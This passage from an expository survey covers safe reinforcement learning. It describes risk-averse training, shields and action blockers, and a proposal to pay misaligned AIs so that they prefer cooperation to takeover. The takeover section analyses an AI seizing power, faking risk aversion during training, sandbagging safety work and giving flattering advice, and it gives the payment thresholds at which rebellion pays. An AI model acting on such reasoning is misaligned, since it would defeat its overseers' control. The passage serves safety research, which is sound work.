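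Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each weighting. According to the cost model used in training, 55% of responses were safe before this stage, 93% after ordinary Safe RLHF with its limit on average cost, and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. RAD with equal weights reached only 92%, so the improvement seems to come from emphasizing the tail rather than from comparing whole distributions. As intended, the CVaR version had a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF, though a higher average cost. It was also less helpful, according to the reward model. Three of the gradual weightings reached 96% with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF, which makes them the better choice for most purposes.

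The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and lost in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Two of the gradual weightings did better, winning 28% to 30% of comparisons and losing about 20%.

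## Making an AI risk-averse about resources

The methods described so far mostly guard against accidents. A capable AI system could also cause a catastrophe on purpose, by seizing power to pursue goals its developers never intended. Researchers call an AI with such goals *misaligned*. To limit the damage, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest in the Forethought proposal that developers train the AI so that each further unit of money or computing power is worth less to it than the last, and pay it for its work. If the AI turned out misaligned, it would still prefer a likely small payment to an unlikely takeover.

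If an AI values resources in strict proportion to their amount, developers would have to offer it too much to dissuade it from attempting a takeover. For example, if it believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. It would have little reason to believe such an offer, and with that many resources it could soon seize the rest.

The idea dates from around 2011, when Shulman argued in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, a conference abstract, that AIs with many different goals would be risk-averse about resources anyway, and that designers could strengthen the tendency. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gave the example of an AI that wants copies of a certain genome. If it wants only a few, a guaranteed trillionth of the universe is enough, so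 it has no reason to gamble, whereas an AI that wants as many as the universe can hold would much prefer a 10% chance of getting everything. Salamon considered the technique worth investigating but not something to count on.

### The price of cooperation

Thornley and MacAskill recommend a particular utility function, which gives the value that the AI places on its total wealth w:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw)

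Here a is the degree of risk aversion (in earlier formulas it stood for an action), and w is wealth in dollars, including the present value of future pay. With a = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $500 has a utility of 0.993. Utility cannot exceed 1 however large w is, so the expected utility of an all-or-nothing gamble on unlimited wealth is no higher than its probability of success.

In their main example, the AI thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of bringing unlimited resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. It could instead cooperate for a payment of $394, although it thinks there is only a 51% chance that the humans will pay. The two options score

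takeover: 0.50 × 1 = 0.5

cooperation: 0.51 × (1 − exp(−3.94)) = 0.5001

and the AI cooperates. More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful takeover, the payment has to exceed

(1/a) ln [ p / (p − q) ]

With a = 0.01, this gives the following prices, rounded up to the dollar:

| Chance of payment | Chance of takeover | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | $22 |
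| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 99% | 99% | no payment is enough |

If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, $394 today is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens or even thousands of times more, in case developers misjudge the AI's attitude to risk or its trust in them. They also suggest paying each running copy separately, since a copy may not care what the others receive.

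A larger a isn't always safer. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for the $394. With a = 0.01, the theft scores 0.09 and the AI cooperates. With a = 0.1, the theft scores 0.63 against 0.51 for cooperation, and the AI steals. Theft becomes the better option at a ≈ 0.07. A smaller a makes cooperation more expensive, but developers may still be able to afford it. At a = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about $1,000, yet $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, would buy its cooperation at the same odds. Thornley and MacAskill expect a day's work by a superintelligent AI to be worth much more than that. Developers therefore don't have to hit a precise value of a.

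This kind of preference is called *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA). "Constant" means that the AI's wealth doesn't affect which gambles it accepts, so the AI wouldn't take more risk as it saved its wages. Extra wealth g multiplies every exp(−aw) by the same factor, exp(−ag), which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Trainers could therefore identify the correct choice without knowing what the AI owns, what it expects to receive, or whether it counts its copies' money as its own.

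### When no payment is enough

The proposal doesn't cover an AI that is nearly sure a takeover would succeed. A wage with a present value of $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so an AI certain of receiving it would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. But if the AI thinks there is only a 90% chance that the humans will keep paying, the threshold falls to just under 90%. A higher wage would hardly raise it, so the developers would need the AI to trust them more.

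Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker AIs will come first, including earlier versions of the same AI during its training. These AIs would have to consider that an apparent opportunity might be a test. Developers could pay them to reveal their real goals, look for security holes, monitor other AIs and help align their successors.

In a debate about the proposal on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that cautious AIs might accept payments until a takeover became safe. A risk-neutral AI might attempt one early and fail, which would be strong public evidence of danger. Thornley answered that an AI would make such an attempt only if it had a real chance of succeeding. Developers could get evidence more safely by giving an AI $100, telling it to donate the money to a named charity, and watching whether it spent the money on something else.

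Greenblatt still expected people to take a failed takeover much more seriously than the results of a deal made in a laboratory. He also doubted that companies would deploy models that openly accept such deals. Companies might instead retrain the models until they stopped accepting, which could select for worse motives. On balance, he would probably choose risk-averse AIs over risk-neutral ones.

Another participant pointed to ways of gaining power that carry little risk for the AI, such as slowly shifting what people value. Risk aversion gives little protection against these, because a risk-averse AI has no special reason to avoid them.

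### Whose losses count

The risk aversion applies to resources the AI itself would own. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot lets an AI choose the route and pays it $10 for the short one and $8 for the long one, whatever happens on the way. The AI takes the short route because it pays more and a wreck wouldn't reduce the AI's pay. If the AI lost money in a wreck, it would switch to the long route once the loss exceeded about $295 (with a = 0.01), whereas a risk-neutral AI would switch at $1,990. Risk aversion therefore allows a smaller fine to deter the AI, but someone still has to notice the harm and impose the fine.

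Making an AI risk-averse about harm in general, and not only about resources, could be dangerous. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

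The proposal also differs from conditional value at risk (CVaR), which applies to a training score and counts only the worst outcomes. CARA applies to resources that the AI could spend and counts every outcome, although very large gains add almost nothing. An agent with CARA preferences that refuses a gamble once also refuses any number of independent copies of it, whereas an agent that maximized the CVaR of a fleet's yearly total accepted a risk that it would have refused on a single trip.

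### From $100 gambles to astronomical ones

Current models are far less risk-averse than the target. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk premiums, the share of a gamble's expected value that a model would give up to avoid the risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium was about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% when the expected value was $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol's premium rose from zero to about 8%, and two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. A model with a 15% premium would value an even chance of $20 million or nothing at $8.5 million, while an AI with a = 0.01 would value it at about $69.

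Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, and they can't safely rehearse a real takeover. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskAverseOOD, a benchmark that measures how well risk aversion learned on small gambles generalizes to much larger ones. Training uses prizes of up to $100. The hardest test uses prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, with an instruction to treat the dollar figures as a stand-in for equally large amounts of resources. The model chooses between gambles, including a Cooperate option that is best for an agent with a = 0.01 and a Rebel option with a higher average payoff but more risk.

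They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in several ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated 1,000 worked answers.
- Tie training was the same, except that in 300 of the questions two or three options tied exactly for best.
- In direct preference optimization, the model learned from 600 pairs of answers to favor the risk-averse answer over the one with the higher average payoff.
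- Activation steering left the weights alone and shifted the model's internal activity toward risk aversion while it ran.

At astronomical stakes, the untrained model chose Cooperate about 2% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning and tie training each raised the rate to around 70%, preference optimization raised it to 52%, and steering raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in Qwen models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, in Gemma-3-12B and in Llama-3.1-8B. The risk aversion partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

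Zhang and colleagues conclude that the aversion doesn't yet transfer consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even their best models chose Rebel about a third of the time. If an AI had ten independent opportunities to rebel and a 70% chance of cooperating each time, it would cooperate in all ten less than 3% of the time. The choices are also hypothetical, so they don't show what a model would do with a real opportunity.

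Another limit is that a model could answer some questions correctly without having learned to weigh a gain against a risk, as a sample question in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The model has $70,000 and can accept either a 14% chance of losing it all, with a modest gain otherwise, or a 22% chance of losing it all, with a large gain otherwise. For an agent with a = 0.01, losing $70,000 is so bad that the gains hardly matter, so the right answer is the option with the smaller chance of loss.

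Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach a general disposition instead of answers to one kind of question. They put a short description of a risk-averse character, including the utility function, in a model's prompt. A second copy of the model, without the description, wrote responses to 960 open-ended situations, and they trained it to match the probabilities that the prompted copy gave to the words in those responses. The training did not include the benchmark's format, a choice between two options with numerical probabilities.

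The results varied by model family. Two Gemma models came to match their prompted copies on the benchmark, while two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing the numbers with words such as "likely" or by asking the model to act through a software tool, the best versions of the Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained with the methods of Zhang and colleagues. On Gemma, those earlier methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question where the gamble was the right choice by a narrow margin. Training a character can therefore make risk aversion less dependent on format, but it doesn't reliably produce the right amount of it.

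### Feigned risk aversion and second thoughts

A misaligned AI could fake risk aversion during training. A risk-neutral AI that takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 gives up only $10 on average. Thornley and MacAskill concede that an AI might fake it successfully if it already wanted vast resources and understood its situation, and that it would then rebel after its release.

They think risk aversion is easier to instill in time than obedience because it is a fairly simple preference. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from a single pass over 32 examples. A wide range of goals would also be acceptable, since even an AI that wants only paperclips is tolerable if it is risk-averse about the resources for making them. In the LessWrong debate, Alex Mallen replied that faking is about as serious a danger here as it is with other goals. GPT-4o's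 fast learning doesn't settle the matter, because a model can learn to give risk-averse answers long before those answers reflect what it would do with real power.

Thornley and MacAskill also propose paying the AI real money during its ordinary training, with each additional point of reward earning more than the last. Suppose the AI gets $69 for 5 points and $230 for 9. A risk-neutral AI that cared about the money would prefer an even chance of 9 points or none, worth $115 on average, to a sure 5 points. But the sure option has the higher average reward, 5 points rather than 4.5, so training pushes the AI away from the gamble. With the right payment rule, the policies that earn the most reward are exactly those that a CARA agent would choose. The method needs tasks with more than two possible scores, because with only two the AI never has to weigh a higher average payment against greater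 risk.

This makes the reward accurate, but it doesn't determine what the AI learns to want. An AI that cared only about its score and ignored the money would behave exactly the same way, so training can't favor the intended motive over caring only about the score.

An AI that acquired the preference might later reason its way out of it. Choosing a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish to most people, but Thornley and MacAskill argue that it is consistent. A CARA agent maximizes expected utility, so it won't accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. It also resists the argument that risks average out over many repetitions or many copies, because if it rejects each gamble, it rejects the whole set. Logic alone therefore doesn't force a perfect CARA agent to change. Real AIs would only approximate the preference, and Thornley and MacAskill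 accept that the approximations might be open to such arguments. They doubt that this would give an AI a reason to abandon the preference, since changing its preferences wouldn't remove its limits as a reasoner.

### Work that nobody can check yet

An AI that is risk-averse about its own money can still be willing to take risks with other people's. Thornley and MacAskill compare it to a hedge fund trader whose bonus scheme can encourage nearly risk-neutral bets with the fund's money. They also argue that small payments could stop a misaligned AI from deliberately underperforming. Suppose completing a safety task would lower the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2% of the universe, while a risk-averse AI with a = 0.01 would do the task for $1.99.

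The difficulty is greatest for research on alignment itself, where an AI could hand over work that looks sound but fails later. Thornley and MacAskill suggest waiting to pay the AI until people can judge the result. At a 10% discount rate, waiting five years raises the price from $394 to about $633. They also suggest auditing parts of the work closely and having other AIs criticize it.

Steven Byrnes, another participant in the LessWrong debate, described a case in which payment encourages bad work. A risk-averse AI advises people on controlling a far more powerful successor. Flattering but useless advice earns the AI $500 today, before the successor destroys it. Honest advice pays only if people accept it, and rebellion has a 50% chance of success. The AI then prefers honest advice to rebellion only if people are more than 50% likely to accept the advice, and the guaranteed $500 makes flattery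 more attractive.

Thornley replied that this result depends on how the AI gets its money. Developers could pay it a basic wage as long as it follows instructions and does nothing suspicious, whether or not they accept its advice. They could then add a bonus years later if the work turns out to be good. Under this scheme, an AI that gives honest advice earns the same wage as one that flatters, plus a chance of the bonus.

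The reply works if the AI is equally likely to keep its wage whether it gives honest or flattering advice. Suppose the wage is worth $500 and honest advice brings a 50% chance of an unlimited bonus. With a = 0.01, the AI would still choose flattery if honesty raised its risk of losing the wage by more than about 0.34 percentage points. With a wage of $1,000, that threshold falls to about 0.002 percentage points. Generous pay makes rebellion unattractive, but it also makes the AI unwilling to risk looking suspicious, and unwelcome advice can look suspicious. Greenblatt raised a related worry that a cautious schemer might avoid every risk, including the risk of making a deal.

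Deferred bonuses also work only if the AI is patient. All four models that Dhoot and colleagues trained became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. If an AI discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, the $633 payment after five years would have to rise to about $3,000. That is still cheap, but an AI that hardly cared about the future wouldn't respond to a deferred bonus of any size.

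### Bribes and threats

If developers can steer an AI with small payments, criminals, foreign governments or other AIs might be able to as well. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion helps, because a risk-averse AI cares about how credible an offer is and hardly at all about its size. If the AI thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and an outsider is 50% likely to pay what it promises, it will prefer the developers' offer however much the outsider promises. The AI also has reason to trust outsiders less, because their messages might be tests and only the developers can build a public record of keeping their promises.

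Threats are harder to answer. In the LessWrong debate, Wei Dai imagined a hostile power that orders the AI to help it take over the world and threatens to destroy the AI's data centers if it refuses. In a second version, the power threatens to create things the AI aims to prevent. The argument about credibility fails in the second version because the CARA utility function has an upper limit but no lower one, so a larger threat can make up for being less believable.

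An example from Thornley and MacAskill's appendix shows how strong the effect is. An AI wants as many blue paperclips and as few red ones as possible, with a = 0.01 per paperclip. An outcome with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. Even a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome lowers expected utility by 4.85, while unlimited blue paperclips add at most 1. The AI would therefore give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid that risk, and a threat to create red paperclips would need very little credibility to influence it.

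A lower limit on utility would remove this weakness. If the AI valued only its own resources and could do no worse than having none, no one could threaten to take more than it already had. The AI would then side with whoever was more likely to carry out their promises and threats.

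## Blocking dangerous actions instead of discouraging them

Most of the methods described so far make dangerous actions less attractive but leave them available. An agent usually learns from a penalty only after it has done some harm. Even then, it can still take the penalized action because it is exploring, has forgotten what it learned, or expects enough reward to make up for the penalty. Suppose the delivery robot has learned that the short route is terrible but still picks a route at random on 5% of its trips to keep exploring. It then takes the short route on 2.5% of trips, however large the penalty, and has about 25 wrecks in a million trips. Removing the short route from its options would prevent all of these wrecks.

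According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), blocking methods often rely on a model of the environment, a set of states known to be safe, or an outside supervisor to recognize dangerous actions in advance.

### A person blocks, then a classifier takes over

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used a human supervisor and then automated the supervisor's job. Their method, Human Intervention RL (HIRL), has three steps:

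1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches a slowed-down game and checks every action the agent proposes. If an action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its reward. The computer records each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
2. The game pauses while a neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to imitate the person. It gives each action a score, and the researchers set the cutoff low enough to catch the catastrophes in their examples, even if it also blocks some safe actions.
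3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker is never switched off.

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games and chose what would count as a catastrophe in each. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The agent could avoid all of these at the last moment, so the supervisor didn't need to be good at the games. A supervisor would need that skill to block a mistake that causes disaster hundreds of steps later.

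Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, HIRL reduced deaths from 5,000 per million frames to about 100.

A second set of agents allows an unusually direct comparison with penalties. They also began under a human supervisor who blocked every catastrophe, but afterwards they were only penalized for catastrophes, not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. They also earned less reward than the blocked agents. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence against penalties, because the learning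 algorithm there reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty couldn't outweigh a good score.

Saunders and colleagues investigated why the penalty failed in Pong by leaving the Blocker on and counting how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe. The agent made 0.012 attempts per episode under normal conditions, when it was still learning and chose its actions partly at random. The rate was 0.079 with learning but no randomness, 0.003 with randomness but no learning, and zero with neither. Continued learning was therefore the main cause, which fits the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues describe. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

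This result also counts against the suggestion in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* to block actions early in training and gradually stop as the agent's own policy becomes safe. The penalized agents were trained in almost exactly this way, except that the blocking ended abruptly.

### An agent that finds the gaps

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this exploit, and deaths stayed rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably never been trained on anything similar, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

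Saunders and colleagues then looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled ones, and retrained it. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, to the 0.0001 given above.

Human labor is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. Collecting them therefore took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from an agent this careful would have taken 110 days. The safer the agent already is, the longer a person must watch it to train a Blocker. The delivery robot comes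 close to a wreck perhaps once in 1,000 trips on the short route, so collecting 120 examples would take 120,000 trips.

Human oversight also takes longer when catastrophes occur late in a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it can fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year. They conclude that their version of HIRL would not scale to such games or to more complex environments.

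The method does save labor when catastrophes are simple and come early. A shorter version of the paper, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), compares 4 hours of labeling in Space Invaders with the 125 hours needed to supervise all 5 million frames of training. The saving seems larger, since labeling every frame at the stated rate of 40,000 frames in 4 hours would take 500 hours.

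### Shields computed from a model

A *shield* can replace the human supervisor if the designers know enough about the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute one before training. This requires a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows" or "an open valve stays open for three seconds". It also requires a simplified model that includes everything the environment might do in response to the agent. The model can leave out probabilities, rewards and any detail that doesn't affect safety.

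The algorithm treats safety as a game against the environment. It finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of this set. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-liter water tank. Each second, up to 2 liters flow in while the valve is open and up to 1 liter flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters and bring the tank to its limit. The algorithm computes this threshold without anyone having to derive it by hand or let a tank overflow.

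The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace only unsafe choices. In the second case, designers may penalize the agent for proposing the unsafe action or give it the reward earned by the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield must stay on after training either way, because the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions.

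If the model is right, the shield provably prevents the agent from ever breaking the rule, and it provably blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation under the model. In a simulated car, the shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In a grid world with bombs, the shielded agent reached the highest reward, but an unshielded agent with large penalties did not. In Seaquest, where intrinsic fear had left the number of lost lives almost unchanged, the shielded agent never broke two rules about when to surface. These rules didn't cover collisions, and the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the game's software.

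Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. The proof also doesn't apply if the environment does something the model excludes. The algorithm must rule out every accident the model allows, so it treats a one-in-a-billion accident like a certain one. It would block the delivery robot's short route, but if the long route also carried a tiny risk of a wreck, it would find no safe route.

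### Shields that allow some risk

Probabilistic shields address this by allowing a small chance of violation. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shielded agent met its safety requirement throughout training in every test environment. Constrained Policy Optimization and a multiplier method also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither found a high-reward policy in every environment, probably because they learn slowly when the safe path is very different from the shortest one.

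Other recent work tries to reduce what the designers must supply. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically, which is possible because its environments are simulations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from experience, so the shield is limited by the data collected so far.

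*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written rules to assess the safety of single steps and a learned critic to assess whole maneuvers, such as driving to the next intersection. The critic learns from experience to estimate the product of the steps' safety probabilities, much as a safety critic does. In a simulated city with a school and a military zone, the shielded agent had 87% fewer violations during training than an unshielded agent and 83% fewer than one with a multiplier. When the critic was trained beforehand, violations were close to zero. These tests used correct rules and perfect sensors, so the gains would probably be smaller in a real vehicle.

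This shield multiplies the probability of choosing each maneuver by the maneuver's estimated safety and rescales the results, so it forbids a maneuver only if its estimated safety is zero. That works well against likely harms but hardly at all against rare ones, so a shield against rare catastrophes needs a strict cutoff. For example, if the delivery robot chose its two routes equally often, a safety of 0.999 for the short route would reduce that route's share of trips only from 50% to 49.97%.

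*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) keeps the strict guarantee in harder control problems. Its filter permits an action only if a backup controller could still bring the machine to a small region proved to be safe. If the agent proposes anything else, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted action. The backup controller is partly a neural network, but the network doesn't have to be proved reliable, because the filter simulates where the controller would take the machine. A poor network therefore reduces performance but not safety. The method kept a simulated vehicle in its lane and flew a simulated quadrotor through loops with 100% safety, and it outperformed all the rival methods. However, the guarantee covers only machines whose dynamics the designers know exactly, because the simulation has to be accurate.

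### Asking a mentor before acting

An agent with no model could ask for help when it is unsure. Some outside knowledge is necessary, because an agent that learns only by trying actions has to guess when one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting ruin.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of survival. The agent tries to make this nearly as high as the mentor's, and it must ask less and less often as it learns. It never observes the chances, only the mentor's answers.

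They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose the situations fall into many groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find it in the others. An agent that rarely asks the mentor must guess in most groups. Each wrong guess may add only a tiny risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The positive result needs further assumptions, the most important being *local generalization*. This means that if the mentor chose an action in one state, taking it in a similar state is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do there. The loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn, for example one with a finite VC dimension. If the class is only known to have a finite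 VC dimension, the environment also must not concentrate too heavily on a few states.

The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's choice, partly by asking the mentor at random moments. Before following a prediction, it finds the nearest earlier state where the mentor made that choice. If that state is more than ε away, the algorithm asks the mentor. Otherwise it follows the prediction, and a mistake adds a risk of at most Lε. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

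The latest version of the theory, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, gives these bounds for T steps and states described by n numbers, leaving out constants and a logarithm:

added risk: T^(−1/(2n+2))

questions to the mentor: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The total added risk over the whole run shrinks toward zero as the planned run gets longer. The 2025 paper also extends the result from survival to reward, showing that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even if some mistakes are irreversible and nobody resets the environment.

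These bounds are encouraging only when n is small. With n = 1 and a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 questions, or 3% of steps. With n = 10, it gives about 534,000, or 53%. Halving the added risk requires a run 16 times as long when n is 1, but about 4 million times as long when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation and requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has. The agent also inherits whatever risks the mentor takes.

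In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing, which always earns zero. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss, so caution is necessary. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, caution prevents the agent from learning anything useful. The approach also works only where doing nothing is safe, which may be true for a surgical robot before the first cut but not for a car on a highway.

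### A blocker can make the same mistakes

A learned blocker is a danger classifier, so it can miss dangers and block harmless actions, just as a fear model can misjudge them. In HIRL, Saunders and colleagues gave blocked and permitted actions equal total weight when training the blockers for Space Invaders and Road Runner, much as Lipton and colleagues balanced their batches. This distorts the scores, but it does less harm in a blocker than in a fear model, because a cutoff depends only on which actions score higher than others. Missed dangers are a more serious problem, because an agent that earns reward from a forbidden outcome will keep trying variations until the blocker misses one, as happened in Road Runner.

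Defenders of blocking can reply that the blocker is separate from the agent, so people can train it, inspect it and then freeze it so that further training can't make it forget. In Road Runner, 20 minutes of inspection helped more than millions of frames of further training had. The Pong Blocker also worked without retraining on agents with other designs and learning algorithms, and it stopped every catastrophe even for an agent that had previously earned rewards for causing them.

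This is a good reply, but it also applies to a fear model, which designers could train in advance, audit and freeze. Unlike a fear model, blocking prevents the agent from accepting a detected danger in exchange for reward, or taking the dangerous action while exploring. But a frozen blocker learns nothing about the new states that a more skilled agent reaches. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human supervisor back from time to time. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training real robots, the intervention agent instead keeps learning alongside the robot's policy. It decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, and a person remains ready to step in if it fails.

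### Guards for software agents

Similar blockers now check the actions of language models that run commands, edit files or send payments. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents an external checker as a complement to safety training, because it doesn't require retraining the model and can catch mistakes that a trained model still makes. In *ToolSafe* (2026), a guard model checks before each action runs whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action is connected to an attack by a third party, and whether the action itself is safe.

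*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of examples that made HIRL laborious. It automatically generates pairs of cases with the same context, one ending in a safe action and the other in an unsafe one. Training then shifts its emphasis between safe and unsafe actions according to how accurately the guard judges each, to reduce both missed dangers and needless blocking.

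The gains from blocking can be modest. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents without a guard made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of tests. Guards reduced this to 7.1% at best, so about two thirds of the unsafe calls still went through. The share of tasks completed stayed between 34% and 38%. The tests compare agents with and without guards, so they don't show whether a penalty during training would have worked better. A guard does have to check the action itself, because for three of the four models, the written answer was a poor predictor of what the model would do. Checking only the written answer worked well for Claude, which tends not to act after refusing in writing. When a guard sent back an explanation and the agent revised its plan, the agent never switched to a different unsafe action. This is more encouraging than the Road Runner result, but it rests on only 31 revisions, and these agents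 were not being trained to find a way past the guard.

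## Whether danger can be learned from few disasters or none

An agent that can learn to avoid disasters only by experiencing them may act for a long time before the first one occurs. The delivery robot's short route carries a 0.001 risk of a wreck per trip, so the robot has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a wreck. A robot with that record has no data that distinguish its route from a perfectly safe one.

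A record without wrecks limits how high the risk can plausibly be. If the risk is p, the chance of n trips without a wreck is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the risk. After 1,000 safe trips the bound is 0.003, and at that risk the short route would average about 7, worse than the long route's 8. The robot would need about 1,500 safe trips before the short route had the better average at the bound. To support the accident rate of one in a billion that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss, a car would need 3 billion trips without an accident.

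Optimizing the worst outcomes makes the shortage of examples worse. A robot that maximizes conditional value at risk (CVaR) at α = 0.01 learns from only the worst 10 of 1,000 trips. When none of the 10 is a wreck, which happens 37% of the time, they all earned the same amount and the robot learns nothing from the 1,000 trips.

### Blindness to success

The same method can also stall when disasters are common. The usual policy gradient for CVaR weights each of the worst episodes by how far its return fell below the best return among them. If these returns are all equal, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. Suppose an untrained robot wrecks on 5% of its trips. In a batch of 1,000 trips, the 10 worst are all wrecks with a return of −1,000, so the robot learns nothing from about 50 wrecks. It also discards some 950 successful trips from which it could have learned what to do instead.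 *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem *blindness to success*.

Their Theorem 1 concerns how long the agent stays stuck. Suppose a share β of the policy's episodes end with the same worst return, and β is larger than α. With N episodes per batch, the chance that learning resumes within M training steps is at most

M × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

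In each batch of 400 episodes (N = 400), the method keeps the 20 worst (α = 0.05), while about 100 share the worst return (β = 0.25). Learning can resume only if a batch contains fewer than 20 of these tied episodes, and the chance of that happening in a million steps is less than one in 10 million. Larger batches make it even less likely, so collecting more episodes per step doesn't help.

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small environment called the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. The short path scores higher than the long one on average, but lower over the worst 5% of episodes.

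During training, the standard CVaR agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. In most batches, the agent scored −32 in all of the worst episodes, reaching neither the guard nor the goal. Starting from an agent that had already learned to maximize the average score didn't help, because that agent preferred the short path.

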